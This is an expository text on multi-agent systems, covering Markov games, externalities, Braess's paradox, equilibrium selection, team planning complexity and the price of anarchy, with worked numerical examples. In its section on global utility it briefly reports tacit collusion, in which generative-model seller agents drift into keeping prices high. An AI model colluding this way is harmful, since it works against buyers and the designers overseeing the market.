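# The gap between individual and global utility in multi-agent systems

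## A model of agents, capabilities, joint transitions and global utility

A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in one environment. An agent is anything that chooses actions to try to maximise a function of its own, called its individual utility. Examples of such systems are drivers on a road network, firms that draw on the same river, and programs that compete for computing time. A separate function, the global utility, scores the system as a whole, for instance by how smoothly traffic flows or how clean the river stays.

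Global utility can be low even when each agent does well by its own utility. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions that crawlers collecting training data for language models recently sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. While a site was down, no crawler could download anything from it.

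Measuring this gap requires a model with explicit parts. The usual choice is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). At each stage, the game is in one of finitely many states and every player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015). Shapley required that play end with probability 1, a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) applies the model to road traffic, where each traveller's reward and next state depend on the states and actions of all the others.

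### The parts of a Markov game

In a small example of the model, two agents share a store, such as a fish stock or a grain reserve, that is either full or empty. While it is full, each agent can Take, for a reward of 2, or Restrain, for a reward of 1. If both restrain, the store stays full. If only one takes, it stays full with probability 1/2, and if both take, it becomes empty. Once empty, it stays empty and the agents receive no further reward.

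The first part of the model is a set of states S, here just "full" and "empty". At each time step, all the agents, numbered 1 to n, simultaneously choose an action.

Agent i's capability in state s is the set of actions open to it there, written Aᵢ(s). Piche and colleagues define their games this way. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) uses a "legality function" for the same purpose, and this function always leaves every agent at least one action. The sets can differ between agents and between states. Some definitions give an agent the same actions in every state, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) does. This loses no generality, because any action unavailable in a state can be replaced by a duplicate of one the agent does have there.

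An agent that sees only part of the state might be unable to tell apart two states in which it has different options, and then it would not know what it can do. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) rules this out by adopting the standard assumption that an agent has the same legal actions in any two states that look the same to it.

A model can also represent a missing capability by keeping the action and changing its effect, as Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) do in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They study agents that team up with unfamiliar partners, and represent a partner's capabilities as a list of ones and zeros. A joint action that needs a capability marked zero leaves the state unchanged. They keep capabilities separate from preferences, which explain what a partner chooses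 among the things it can do. Keeping the action matters when one agent has to guess what another can do, since it may then plan around a lift that never happens and lose a step. If every agent's abilities are common knowledge, deleting the action is simpler. "Capability" can also mean, more loosely, how well an agent chooses among its actions. A Markov game has no separate component for this, which shows up only in the policies that the agents manage to find.

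The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the list of all agents' actions at one step. The joint transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the joint action a. Earlier history does not change these probabilities once s and a are fixed, a condition called the Markov property.

An example from Berthon and colleagues shows why the distribution has to be joint. Two companies use one river, and at every step each of them either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. Water quality is low, normal or high. It rises a level if both companies treat and falls a level if both discharge. If only one treats, normal quality is equally likely to rise or fall. High or low quality stays the same with probability 75%; otherwise, high quality drops and low quality improves. The effect of one company treating its water therefore depends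 on what the other does. At normal quality, treating guarantees an improvement if the other company also treats, but gives only a 50% chance of one if the other discharges.

Each agent also has a reward function rᵢ(s, a), which gives its reward for that step. In general, this reward depends on the whole joint action. In the store example, it depends only on the agent's own choice, so Take earns a reward of 2 whether or not the other agent also takes. The agents can harm each other only through the transition distribution, by making the store more likely to run out.

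A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.6, a reward one step ahead is weighted by 60% and a reward two steps ahead by 36%. The weights are the same if the game has a 40% chance of stopping after every step, which is close to Shapley's original set-up.

The last ingredient is behaviour. A policy πᵢ gives the probability with which agent i picks each of its actions in each state, and a joint policy π is one policy per agent. Policies can also depend on history, but the simplest ones look only at the current state. Individual utility is then the expected discounted return:

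Uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

For policies that look only at the state, a recursive form is easier to compute with. Write Vᵢ(s) for agent i's expected return from state s onward. Then

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and the expectation is over the actions that the policies produce in s. This is the Bellman equation: the value now is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next.

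Deng and colleagues simplify the problem by holding the other agents' policies fixed and averaging over their actions. The transition probabilities and expected rewards then depend only on agent i's action, so agent i faces an ordinary one-agent decision problem.

### Two sources of the global utility

Nothing so far scores the system. The global utility, W, does that, and it comes from one of two places.

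The global utility can be an aggregate of the individual utilities. The most common aggregate is the sum, U₁ + … + Uₙ. Piche and colleagues use it in one training set-up, where they replace each agent's reward with the total of all agents' rewards. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Ying, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the number of agents is fixed. In that paper, each individual utility can be any function, linear or not, of how often the agent visits each state and uses each action there, so an agent can aim to explore widely or to imitate an expert. The usual discounted return is the linear case.

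The minimum, W = min(U₁, …, Uₙ), scores a system by its worst-off member. Unlike the sum, it cannot be computed step by step, because it depends on each agent's whole return. Suppose two agents take turns receiving 1 and 0. The smaller reward at every step is 0, but at γ = 0.6 the agent that goes second has a return of about 0.94, so W is 0.94.

A designer can also set W without reference to what the agents want. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a system of generative-model agents as having both individual utilities and a system-level objective, which is a function of state and joint action that the designer specifies before the agents start. The definition puts no condition on how the objective relates to the individual utilities. One of the risks the paper studies is tacit collusion, in which seller agents drift into keeping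 prices high. This looks like a success if W is the sum of the sellers' utilities, but a designer who wanted an efficient market would score the same behaviour as a failure.

### Equilibrium, Pareto optimality and loss

A joint policy is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) if no agent can raise its own utility by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i,

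Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

Deng and colleagues use a stricter version, the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which policies depend only on the current state and the condition holds from every possible state of the game. This excludes equilibria that rest on threats an agent would not want to carry out. Shapley proved that such an equilibrium exists in discounted games between two players with opposed interests, and Arlington Fink later extended the result to any number of players with any rewards.

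An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to compute. Deng and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-step game. The result makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. It also gives some reason to be cautious about using equilibrium as a forecast, because the agents in a large system may never reach one, and the outcome they do reach could give a higher or lower W than an equilibrium would.

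A joint policy is Pareto optimal if no other joint policy gives some agent more utility without giving another agent less. The definition of equilibrium does not include this condition, and it does not refer to W. Any joint policy that maximises the sum of utilities is Pareto optimal, because raising one agent's utility without lowering another's would raise the sum. However, a Pareto optimal joint policy need not maximise the sum. An outcome in which one agent has nearly everything can also be Pareto optimal, as long as helping the others would reduce that agent's utility.

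The loss compares what the agents reach with what was possible:

loss(π) = max W − W(π)

where the maximum runs over all joint policies that the agents' capabilities allow. One can picture a planner who chooses every agent's action but has no powers that the agents lack. A task that no combination of agents could perform therefore adds nothing to the loss. If a game has several equilibria, the loss depends on which of them the agents settle into.

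### Team games, zero-sum games and the rest

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, sort games by how the agents' reward functions relate: cooperative, competitive or mixed.

In a cooperative game, or team game, all agents have the same reward function and so the same utility, W. Any joint policy that maximises W is an equilibrium, because no agent can gain by leaving it. A team can still incur a loss, because some equilibria don't maximise W. Suppose two agents each choose between two meeting points. Each gets 10 if they meet at the first, 1 if they meet at the second, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the second is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone gets 0.

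The problem is harder when each agent sees only part of the situation. The standard model for a team whose members see different things is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) defined it, and more recent work such as *R3DM* (2025) still builds on it. The transitions and the single shared reward depend on all agents' actions, as in any team game. After each step, however, an agent receives only its own observation, and its policy maps the history of those observations to an action. Two robots pushing a box are in this position if stopping to talk takes time they could spend pushing.

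Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for such a team over a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general. Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents with identical interests. Each agent sees one square of a huge grid and names a tile for it without knowing which square the other saw. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. To be safe for every pair of squares, both agents must in effect use the same complete tiling, and the difficulty lies in finding one.

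In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always add up to zero. If W is the sum of rewards, every joint policy scores 0, so the loss is always 0. The loss can be nonzero only under a different W, such as the minimum reward or a designer's own objective.

All other games are general-sum, with no restriction on the rewards. Piche and colleagues single out social dilemmas, which are general-sum games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate.

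### The shared store at a discount of 0.6

The store is a general-sum game small enough to solve by hand. Let policies depend only on the state. The agents have nothing to decide once the store is empty, so a deterministic policy is a choice between Take and Restrain while the store is full. Let V be the value of the full store to an agent. The empty store has value 0.

If both agents restrain, each gets 1 now and faces the same full store at the next step, with the value from then on weighted at 60%. So V = 1 + 0.6V, which gives V = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

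If one agent takes and the other restrains, the store survives the step with probability 1/2, and the weight on the future falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. For the agent that takes, V = 2 + 0.3V, so V = 2/0.7, or about 2.86. For the agent that restrains, V = 1 + 0.3V, so V = 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

If both take, each gets 2 and the store is gone.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | U₁ | U₂ | W as the sum | W as the minimum |
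|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, Restrain | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Take, Restrain | 2.86 | 1.43 | 4.29 | 1.43 |
| Restrain, Take | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 1.43 |
| Take, Take | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Take is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Against an agent that restrains it yields 2.86 instead of 2.5, and against an agent that takes it yields 2 instead of 1.43. Randomising does not help either. If agent 1 takes with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the store survives a step with probability 1 − (p + q)/2, and the Bellman equation gives

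U₁ = (1 + p) / (0.4 + 0.3(p + q))

which increases with p for every value of q. Both agents taking is therefore the only equilibrium in policies of this kind.

The sum is largest, at 5, when both agents restrain. The equilibrium gives 4, a loss of 1. It is also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto optimal, because each agent would get 2.5 instead of 2 if both restrained. The outcomes in which one agent takes and the other restrains are Pareto optimal, because the agent that takes gets 2.86, the most an agent can get from this store under any joint policy, and any change would leave that agent with less.

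At this discount factor, agents can't sustain cooperation even if they remember past actions and each threatens to take forever once the other stops restraining itself. An agent that breaks the agreement collects 2 immediately. The store survives with probability 1/2, in which case the punishment phase that follows is still worth 2 to that agent. Its total is 2 + 0.6 × 1/2 × 2 = 2.6, which is more than the 2.5 it would get from continued restraint. No harsher punishment exists, because an agent can always secure 2 from a full store by taking.

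Now let W be the minimum instead. The best outcome is still mutual restraint, at 2.5, and the equilibrium scores 2, for a loss of 0.5. That does not make the problem half as serious, since the two versions of W are on different scales and the shortfall is a fifth of the best value in both. (The price of anarchy avoids the difficulty by dividing where the loss subtracts.)

The choice of W does change the order of the outcomes below the best. Suppose one agent will take no matter what, and a rule could restrain only the other. If W is the sum, the rule is an improvement, because W is 4.29 with one taker and 4 with two. If W is the minimum, the rule does harm, because the restrained agent ends up with 1.43, while both would have 2 if it also took.

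A designer's own W can make the loss even larger or smaller. A conservation agency that cares only about the store might score 1 for each step that begins with the store full, with the same discount. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.5 and the equilibrium 1, so the loss is 1.5, or 60% of the best value. If the designer is instead a contractor whose job is to empty the store as fast as possible, the same equilibrium has no loss.

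## How choices that serve each agent can lower the global utility

In the shared-store example, taking from the store gives an agent an extra 1 immediately but makes the store more likely to run out. An empty store harms both agents, but each agent's utility includes only the harm to itself. The harm to the other agent is an externality, which is an effect of an agent's action on others that its own utility excludes. Externalities can cause harm within a single step or over many. Global utility can also be lost when a system has several equilibria and the agents have no way to settle on the best one, even if they all have the same utility.

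### Six travellers and a new road

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a link to a road network can make journeys slower if all drivers choose the route that is quickest for themselves. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six travellers who go from a town S to a town D through either A or B. The roads S–A and B–D are short but narrow, and the travel time on each is 10x when x travellers use it. The roads A–D and S–B are long but wide, and the travel time on each is 50 + x. Three travellers go through A and three through B, so each has a total travel time of 30 + 53 = 83.

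Now a new road with cost 10 + x opens from A to B. It creates a third route, S–A–B–D, which uses both narrow roads and avoids both long ones.

| Travellers on upper, new and lower route | Cost per traveller on each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 3 | 83, –, 83 | 498 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 82, 81, 93 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92, 92, 92 | 552 |

The first traveller to switch from the upper route to the new one has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. The two who stay on the upper route save 1 each because A–D has one fewer user. But B–D now has four users instead of three, which adds 10 to the cost of each of the three travellers on the lower route. The switch therefore saves 4 in total but adds 30. One of the lower-route travellers can then reduce their own cost from 93 to 92 by switching to the new route, which leaves two travellers on each route, all with a cost of 92.

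No traveller can gain by switching routes alone. A traveller who leaves the new route for the upper one still drives on S–A, which still has four users and costs 40. The long road A–D now has three users and costs 53, so the journey costs 93 instead of 92. Switching to the lower route also raises the cost to 93. For a traveller on the upper route, either alternative costs 103. If both users of the new road left it together, one for each side, everyone's cost would return to 83, but either of them could then reduce their own cost by 2 by going back.

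A planner could do no better than to leave the new road empty. If W is minus the total cost, the loss is 552 − 498 = 54, or 9 per traveller.

The road does help when traffic is light. It cuts a lone traveller's delay from 61 to 31, and with two travellers it cuts each one's delay from 61 to 52. With three travellers, all of them take the new route and each has a delay of 73. Before the road opened, two of them had a delay of 72 and the third had a delay of 61.

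The same arithmetic applies to any link that congests. Suppose a link has y users, who each pay V(y). One more user pays V(y + 1), but adds

(y + 1)V(y + 1) − yV(y)

to the total cost. The difference, y[V(y + 1) − V(y)], is the externality. On B–D it is 3 × 10 = 30 for the first traveller to switch.

Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks, according to the history in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026). *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) lists internet routing, power grids and city roads among the places where the paradox matters in practice.

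### Costs that fall on later steps

Making each agent count the costs of everyone now on the network would fix the road example but would not be enough in general, because a choice can also raise costs for traffic that has not set out yet. Wolpert and Tumer prove this with a single router that sends one packet per step, over link A or link B. If a share x of the last 1,000 packets went over A, the next packet costs x² on A and 1 − x on B.

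A rule that minimises the cost of current traffic always picks the cheaper link. It therefore keeps the two costs about equal, at x² = 1 − x, which gives x ≈ 0.618 and an average cost of about 0.382 per packet. The long-run average is x³ + (1 − x)², and this is lowest at x ≈ 0.549, where it is about 0.369. (Wolpert and Tumer's proof uses bounds: at least 0.380 for the rule, at most 0.371 for the best split.)

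At the balanced point, a packet's cost is 0.382 on either link, so the rule favors neither. But choosing A over B is worse for later packets overall, because it adds about 0.76 to the total cost of packets that use A during the next 1,000 steps and subtracts only about 0.38 from the total for those that use B. In Markov game terms, recent use is the state, and a routing choice harms later packets through the transition distribution.

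The shared store works the same way, since the agents there affect each other only through the chance that the store survives. How much this matters depends on the discount factor γ, which was 0.6 in the calculation so far. For a general γ, the values with a full store are:

- 1/(1 − γ) for each agent if both restrain
- 2 for each agent if both take
- 2/(1 − γ/2) for the taker and 1/(1 − γ/2) for the other agent if only one takes.

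Mutual restraint beats mutual taking when 1/(1 − γ) > 2, or γ > 1/2. Restraining is the better reply to restraint only when 1/(1 − γ) > 2/(1 − γ/2), which requires γ > 2/3. Taking is the better reply to taking at every γ below 1.

| γ | W, both restrain | W, one takes | W, both take | Equilibria | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4 | both take | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.29 | 4 | both take | 1 |
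| 0.7 | 6.67 | 4.62 | 4 | both restrain; both take | 0 or 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 20.00 | 5.45 | 4 | both restrain; both take | 0 or 16 |

Below 1/2, emptying the store in the first step is best for the agents both individually and jointly, so doing so loses no global utility. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the game is a social dilemma, as it was at 0.6. Above 2/3, it is an equilibrium for both agents to restrain themselves, and also for both to take.

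If γ is the probability that the game continues after each step, these boundaries correspond to expected game lengths of two and three steps. *Beliefs and Cooperation* makes the general point that people who expect an interaction to end soon have reason to favour immediate returns, while those who expect it to last may gain by cooperating.

The loss can grow as agents give more weight to the future. As γ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the loss grows from 0 to 2, because the agents still take and what they give up is worth more. Memory lowers the upper end of this range slightly, from 2/3 to about 0.618, because agents that remember past actions can threaten to take forever after the first breach. This threat fails at γ = 0.6 but works from γ ≈ 0.618, where continued restraint, worth 1/(1 − γ), equals the 2 + γ that an agent expects from breaking the agreement.

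Sharing a commons among more agents adds a further difficulty. In the harvesting game of *Refundable Deposits* (2026), each player's extraction depletes the stock and makes future harvesting more expensive for everyone. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) tests learning agents in Commons Harvest, a game where apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left. An agent keeps every apple it picks, but slower regrowth harms the whole group. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents ate everything and nothing grew back. This fits the externality account, since each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss as the group grows, although the paper also attributes the result to the difficulty of coordinating.

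### Several equilibria and no way to choose

At γ = 0.9, a loss from the store is no longer inevitable, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium worth 10 to each agent. But mutual taking is also an equilibrium, because an agent that restrains alone gets 1.82 instead of 2. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two occurs, and W is 20 under mutual restraint but 4 under mutual taking.

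An agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other agent to do. Suppose it thinks the other agent is equally likely to take for the whole game or to restrain for the whole game. At γ = 0.7, taking yields (3.08 + 2)/2 = 2.54 on average and restraining yields (3.33 + 1.54)/2 = 2.44, so the agent takes. At γ = 0.9, taking yields 2.82 on average and restraining yields 5.91, so it restrains.

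In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff when the other agent is equally likely to choose either action. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than the alternative does. At 0.7, the risk-dominant equilibrium is not the payoff-dominant one, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that learners who explore at random tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. A designer who checked only that a good equilibrium exists could therefore still see a loss of 2.67.

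The agents might also disagree about which equilibrium is better. Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers with one packet each. A shared link costs x³ in total when x packets use it, and each router also has a private link that costs 2. The best arrangement puts one packet on the shared link and the other on a private link, for a total cost of 3. There are two such arrangements, and each router prefers the one in which it uses the shared link. If both routers assume the shared link is unused, both use it and the total cost is 8.

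The routers could instead randomise. If packets on the shared link split its cost equally, in equilibrium each router uses it with probability 1/3. Each router's expected cost is then 2, the same as on the private link. The expected total is 4, so without a way to take turns or draw lots together, the routers get no benefit from the shared link.

Learning alone does not solve the selection problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) explains that the agents all adjust their policies at once, and each agent's adjustments change the returns of all the others. The equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and how their adjustments interact.

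### Loss when all agents share one utility

Agents with a shared utility have no externalities, because any effect one agent has on the others' utility is also an effect on its own. They can still settle on a joint choice that is worse for all of them than another. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces the climbing game to show how this happens. Agents A and B each pick one of three actions, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell. The averages are each action's expected utility when the partner picks at random.

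| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Average for B | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, at (a₀, b₀). Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Early on, both agents choose almost at random, so each action's estimate is close to its average in the table. The penalty of −30 makes the estimates for a₀ and b₀ very low, and the agents settle at (a₂, b₂), which yields 5.

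That is not an equilibrium, and B eventually finds that b₁ yields 6 against a₂. Once B switches, A finds that a₁ yields 7 against b₁. The agents stay at (a₁, b₁) because either would lose by changing alone, and moving alone to a₀ or b₀ would lower the utility by 37. The loss is 11 − 7 = 4. Even if B played only b₀ and b₁, a₀ would be A's best action only if B chose b₀ more than about 77% of the time.

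*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term relative overgeneralisation for the failure in which learners are drawn to a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against arbitrary partners.

More information about the game helps less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier found that agents that learn a value for every joint action did not do much better than agents that track only their own actions, because they still weighted those values by what they expected the partner to do. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same problem in a more recent method that uses a critic, a component that estimates the value of joint actions during training. The critic can represent all of these values correctly, but each agent's update still averages over the other agent's current behaviour, and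 the agents converge to (a₂, b₂).

One remedy is optimism, where an agent judges an action by its value when the partner responds well. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) tests a version of this and reports that it reaches the payoff of 11 in the climbing game, while the same method without optimism stops at a local optimum. Claus and Boutilier had already found a weakness of optimism in another game, which has two equilibria worth 10 each and a penalty when the agents choose actions from different equilibria. Purely optimistic agents did badly there because both optimal actions looked equally good and the agents ignored what the partner was doing. Versions that also used beliefs about the partner reached an optimal equilibrium every time.

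Garrido-Merchán gives a starker example of the same difficulty. Two agents each score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run might produce a pair that always sends 0, and another a pair that always sends 1. Both pairs get perfect scores, but an agent from the first run scores 0 when paired with an agent from the second. Scores from the separate runs don't show this, so he recommends testing agents with partners from other runs.

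When the environment has several states, the way agents affect each other's state transitions can lead them to a worse joint policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives a two-agent example in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, but its transition out of one state depends on whether the other agent is in the same state. One joint policy is strictly better than another, but agents that start near the worse policy and follow the gradient of the team's average reward move towards that policy.

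### What partial observation adds

Garrido-Merchán uses an example with two rescuers to show what happens when teammates see different things. A victim is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and must then enter a door. They score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one, and they incur a penalty p if they choose different doors.

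If each agent follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. Their expected score is 6 + 0.32p. With p = −2 this is 5.36, the best they can do. With p = −20 it is −0.4, and they would do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which has an expected score of 0. Ignoring the signals becomes the better choice when p falls below −18.75. A planner who saw both signals would have an expected score of 6.0 for either value of p.

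The gap of 6.0 measures what the rescuers would gain by sharing their signals. If the planner has to work with each rescuer's own signal, the best attainable score at p = −20 is 0, and by that comparison there is no loss.

Partial observation can also cause learning to stop at a suboptimal policy. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), two agents each move between states 0 and 1. They benefit when their states match, and benefit most when both are in state 1. Each sees only its own state. If both always go to 0, no small change to either policy improves the result, so gradient learning can stop there. If each agent could see both states, and every combination of states were possible at the start, no such stopping point would exist.

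Planning for such a team, modeled as a Dec-POMDP, is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. With three or more agents, this holds even if their observations together reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues expect an exact solution to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent with partial observations, planning is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time. A single agent that sees the state can plan in polynomial time.

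Teams are harder to plan for because each agent needs a rule that covers every history it might have seen, and the value of each rule depends on the other agents' rules. The rescuers have four rules each, which makes 16 possible pairs. According to Garrido-Merchán, three agents with eight observations and four actions have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules for a single step.

Planning for a team is easier when the agents' observations together determine the state and no agent affects another's transitions or observations. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is then NP-complete. That is still hard, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty in the general case comes from agents influencing one another through the environment.

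### When a team behaves as one agent

Agents that share a utility can still fail to maximise it, so a shared utility is not enough to make a group behave as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a test for when a group does behave as one. The test compares a detailed causal model that includes every agent with a simpler model in which one agent replaces the group. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model predicts the same behaviour as the detailed one, including after interventions such as a change in the payoffs.

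In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each agent plays a best response to the other, both matching outcomes are equilibria. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the outcome worth 2. Modeling the pair as a single agent therefore gives the wrong prediction that they will always both choose 1, so the pair is not a collective agent.

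The result changes if each agent chooses as if the other will then respond as well as possible, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Both agents now choose 1, and the single-agent model is correct. This depends on having one best outcome. If both matches were worth 2, each agent could justify either choice and they might still fail to match, as in Garrido-Merchán's example with the two symbols.

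A group can also pass the test without a shared utility. Actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, combines an actor that maximises a predicted reward with a critic that minimises the error of the prediction. Neither part's utility is the actual reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair still behaves as a single agent that maximises the actual reward.

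They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set each country's pollution level. They then changed how much the citizens valued polluting. When each country adopted the median vote, a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels with 89% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. The voting rule therefore affects whether a country can be treated as one agent. But even a country that can be treated this way considers only the harm to its own citizens, so its pollution still imposes an externality on the other four.

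## The price of anarchy as a measure of the loss

The size of the loss depends on the scale of W, so losses in different systems are hard to compare. The price of anarchy is a ratio instead: the result at the worst equilibrium divided by the best attainable result. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999. For a global utility W or a global cost C, it is

price of anarchy = W(worst equilibrium) / max W, at most 1

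price of anarchy = C(worst equilibrium) / min C, at least 1

A value of 1 means that no equilibrium loses anything. (Many papers put the optimum on top for utilities too, so that every ratio is at least 1. The figures here are converted where necessary.)

The price of stability is the same ratio taken at the best equilibrium, which is the best result an organiser could propose that no agent would want to leave. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the name in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*.

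In the shared store at γ = 0.6, the only equilibrium gives W = 4 and the best value is 5, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the best value is 20, and mutual restraint and mutual taking are both equilibria, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 0.2. A large gap between the two ratios suggests that helping the agents coordinate could recover much of the loss.

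Sometimes even the best equilibrium costs much more than the optimum. Suppose four agents each need a network connection. They can share a link that costs 1.01 in total, split equally among its users, or buy private links that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. Sharing costs each agent about 0.2525, so the agent with the cheapest private link leaves. The remaining three would pay about 0.337 each, so the agent whose private link costs 1/3 leaves, and so on until nobody shares and the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 instead of 1.01. With k agents, the total is close to the natural logarithm of k plus a constant. Chen and Roughgarden (2007), in *Network Design with Weighted Players*, report that logarithmic growth is the worst possible for this kind of cost sharing when the agents are identical.

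### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of the price of anarchy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In it, a thousand drivers travel between two towns. A wide road always takes 1 minute, and a narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than 1 minute, so a driver who is on it has no reason to leave. If everyone uses it, the total is 1,000 minutes. If only x drivers use it, the total is

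x²/1000 + (1000 − x)

which is lowest at x = 500. Half the drivers then spend half a minute each and the other half spend 1 minute each, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750. The price of anarchy is 1000/750 = 4/3.

The cause is an externality, as in Braess's paradox. Each driver on the full narrow road delays each of the 999 others by a thousandth of a minute. The total delay is 0.999 minutes, almost as long as the driver's own journey.

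The ratio depends on the number of drivers. With 500, putting everyone on the narrow road is both the best arrangement and an equilibrium, so the ratio is 1. With 2,000, the total travel time is 2,000 minutes in the worst equilibrium and 1,750 in the best arrangement, so the ratio is about 1.14.

### Bounds that hold for every network

The price of anarchy is more useful when it covers a whole class of games, because a designer may not know the exact network or demand. The price of anarchy for a class is the worst ratio of any game in that class.

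A road's delay is linear if it is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the number of users. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if every road's delay is linear and drivers are so numerous that each has a negligible effect, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for every network and every pattern of trips. No network of this kind is therefore worse than Pigou's two roads.

With finitely many drivers, the bound is 5/2, which two groups of researchers proved independently in 2005. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, give a game with only three agents that attains it. There are six links, and the delay on each equals its number of users. Each agent can use a set of three links or a set of two:

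| Agent | Three links | Two links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |

If all agents use their two links, no link has more than one user and the total cost is 6. If all use their three links, links 1, 4 and 5 have two users each. Each agent's cost is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. If one agent alone switched to its two links, one of them would already have one user and the other would have two, so the agent's cost would still be 2 + 3 = 5. The price of anarchy is 15/6 = 5/2. The arrangement with total cost 6 is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

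Steeper delays make the bound much worse. Chandan and colleagues computed these values for games with up to 25 agents:

| Delay on each link | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Square root of the number of users | 1.50 |
| Logarithm of the number of users, plus 1 | 1.835 |
| Linear | 2.5 |
| Quadratic | 9.58 |
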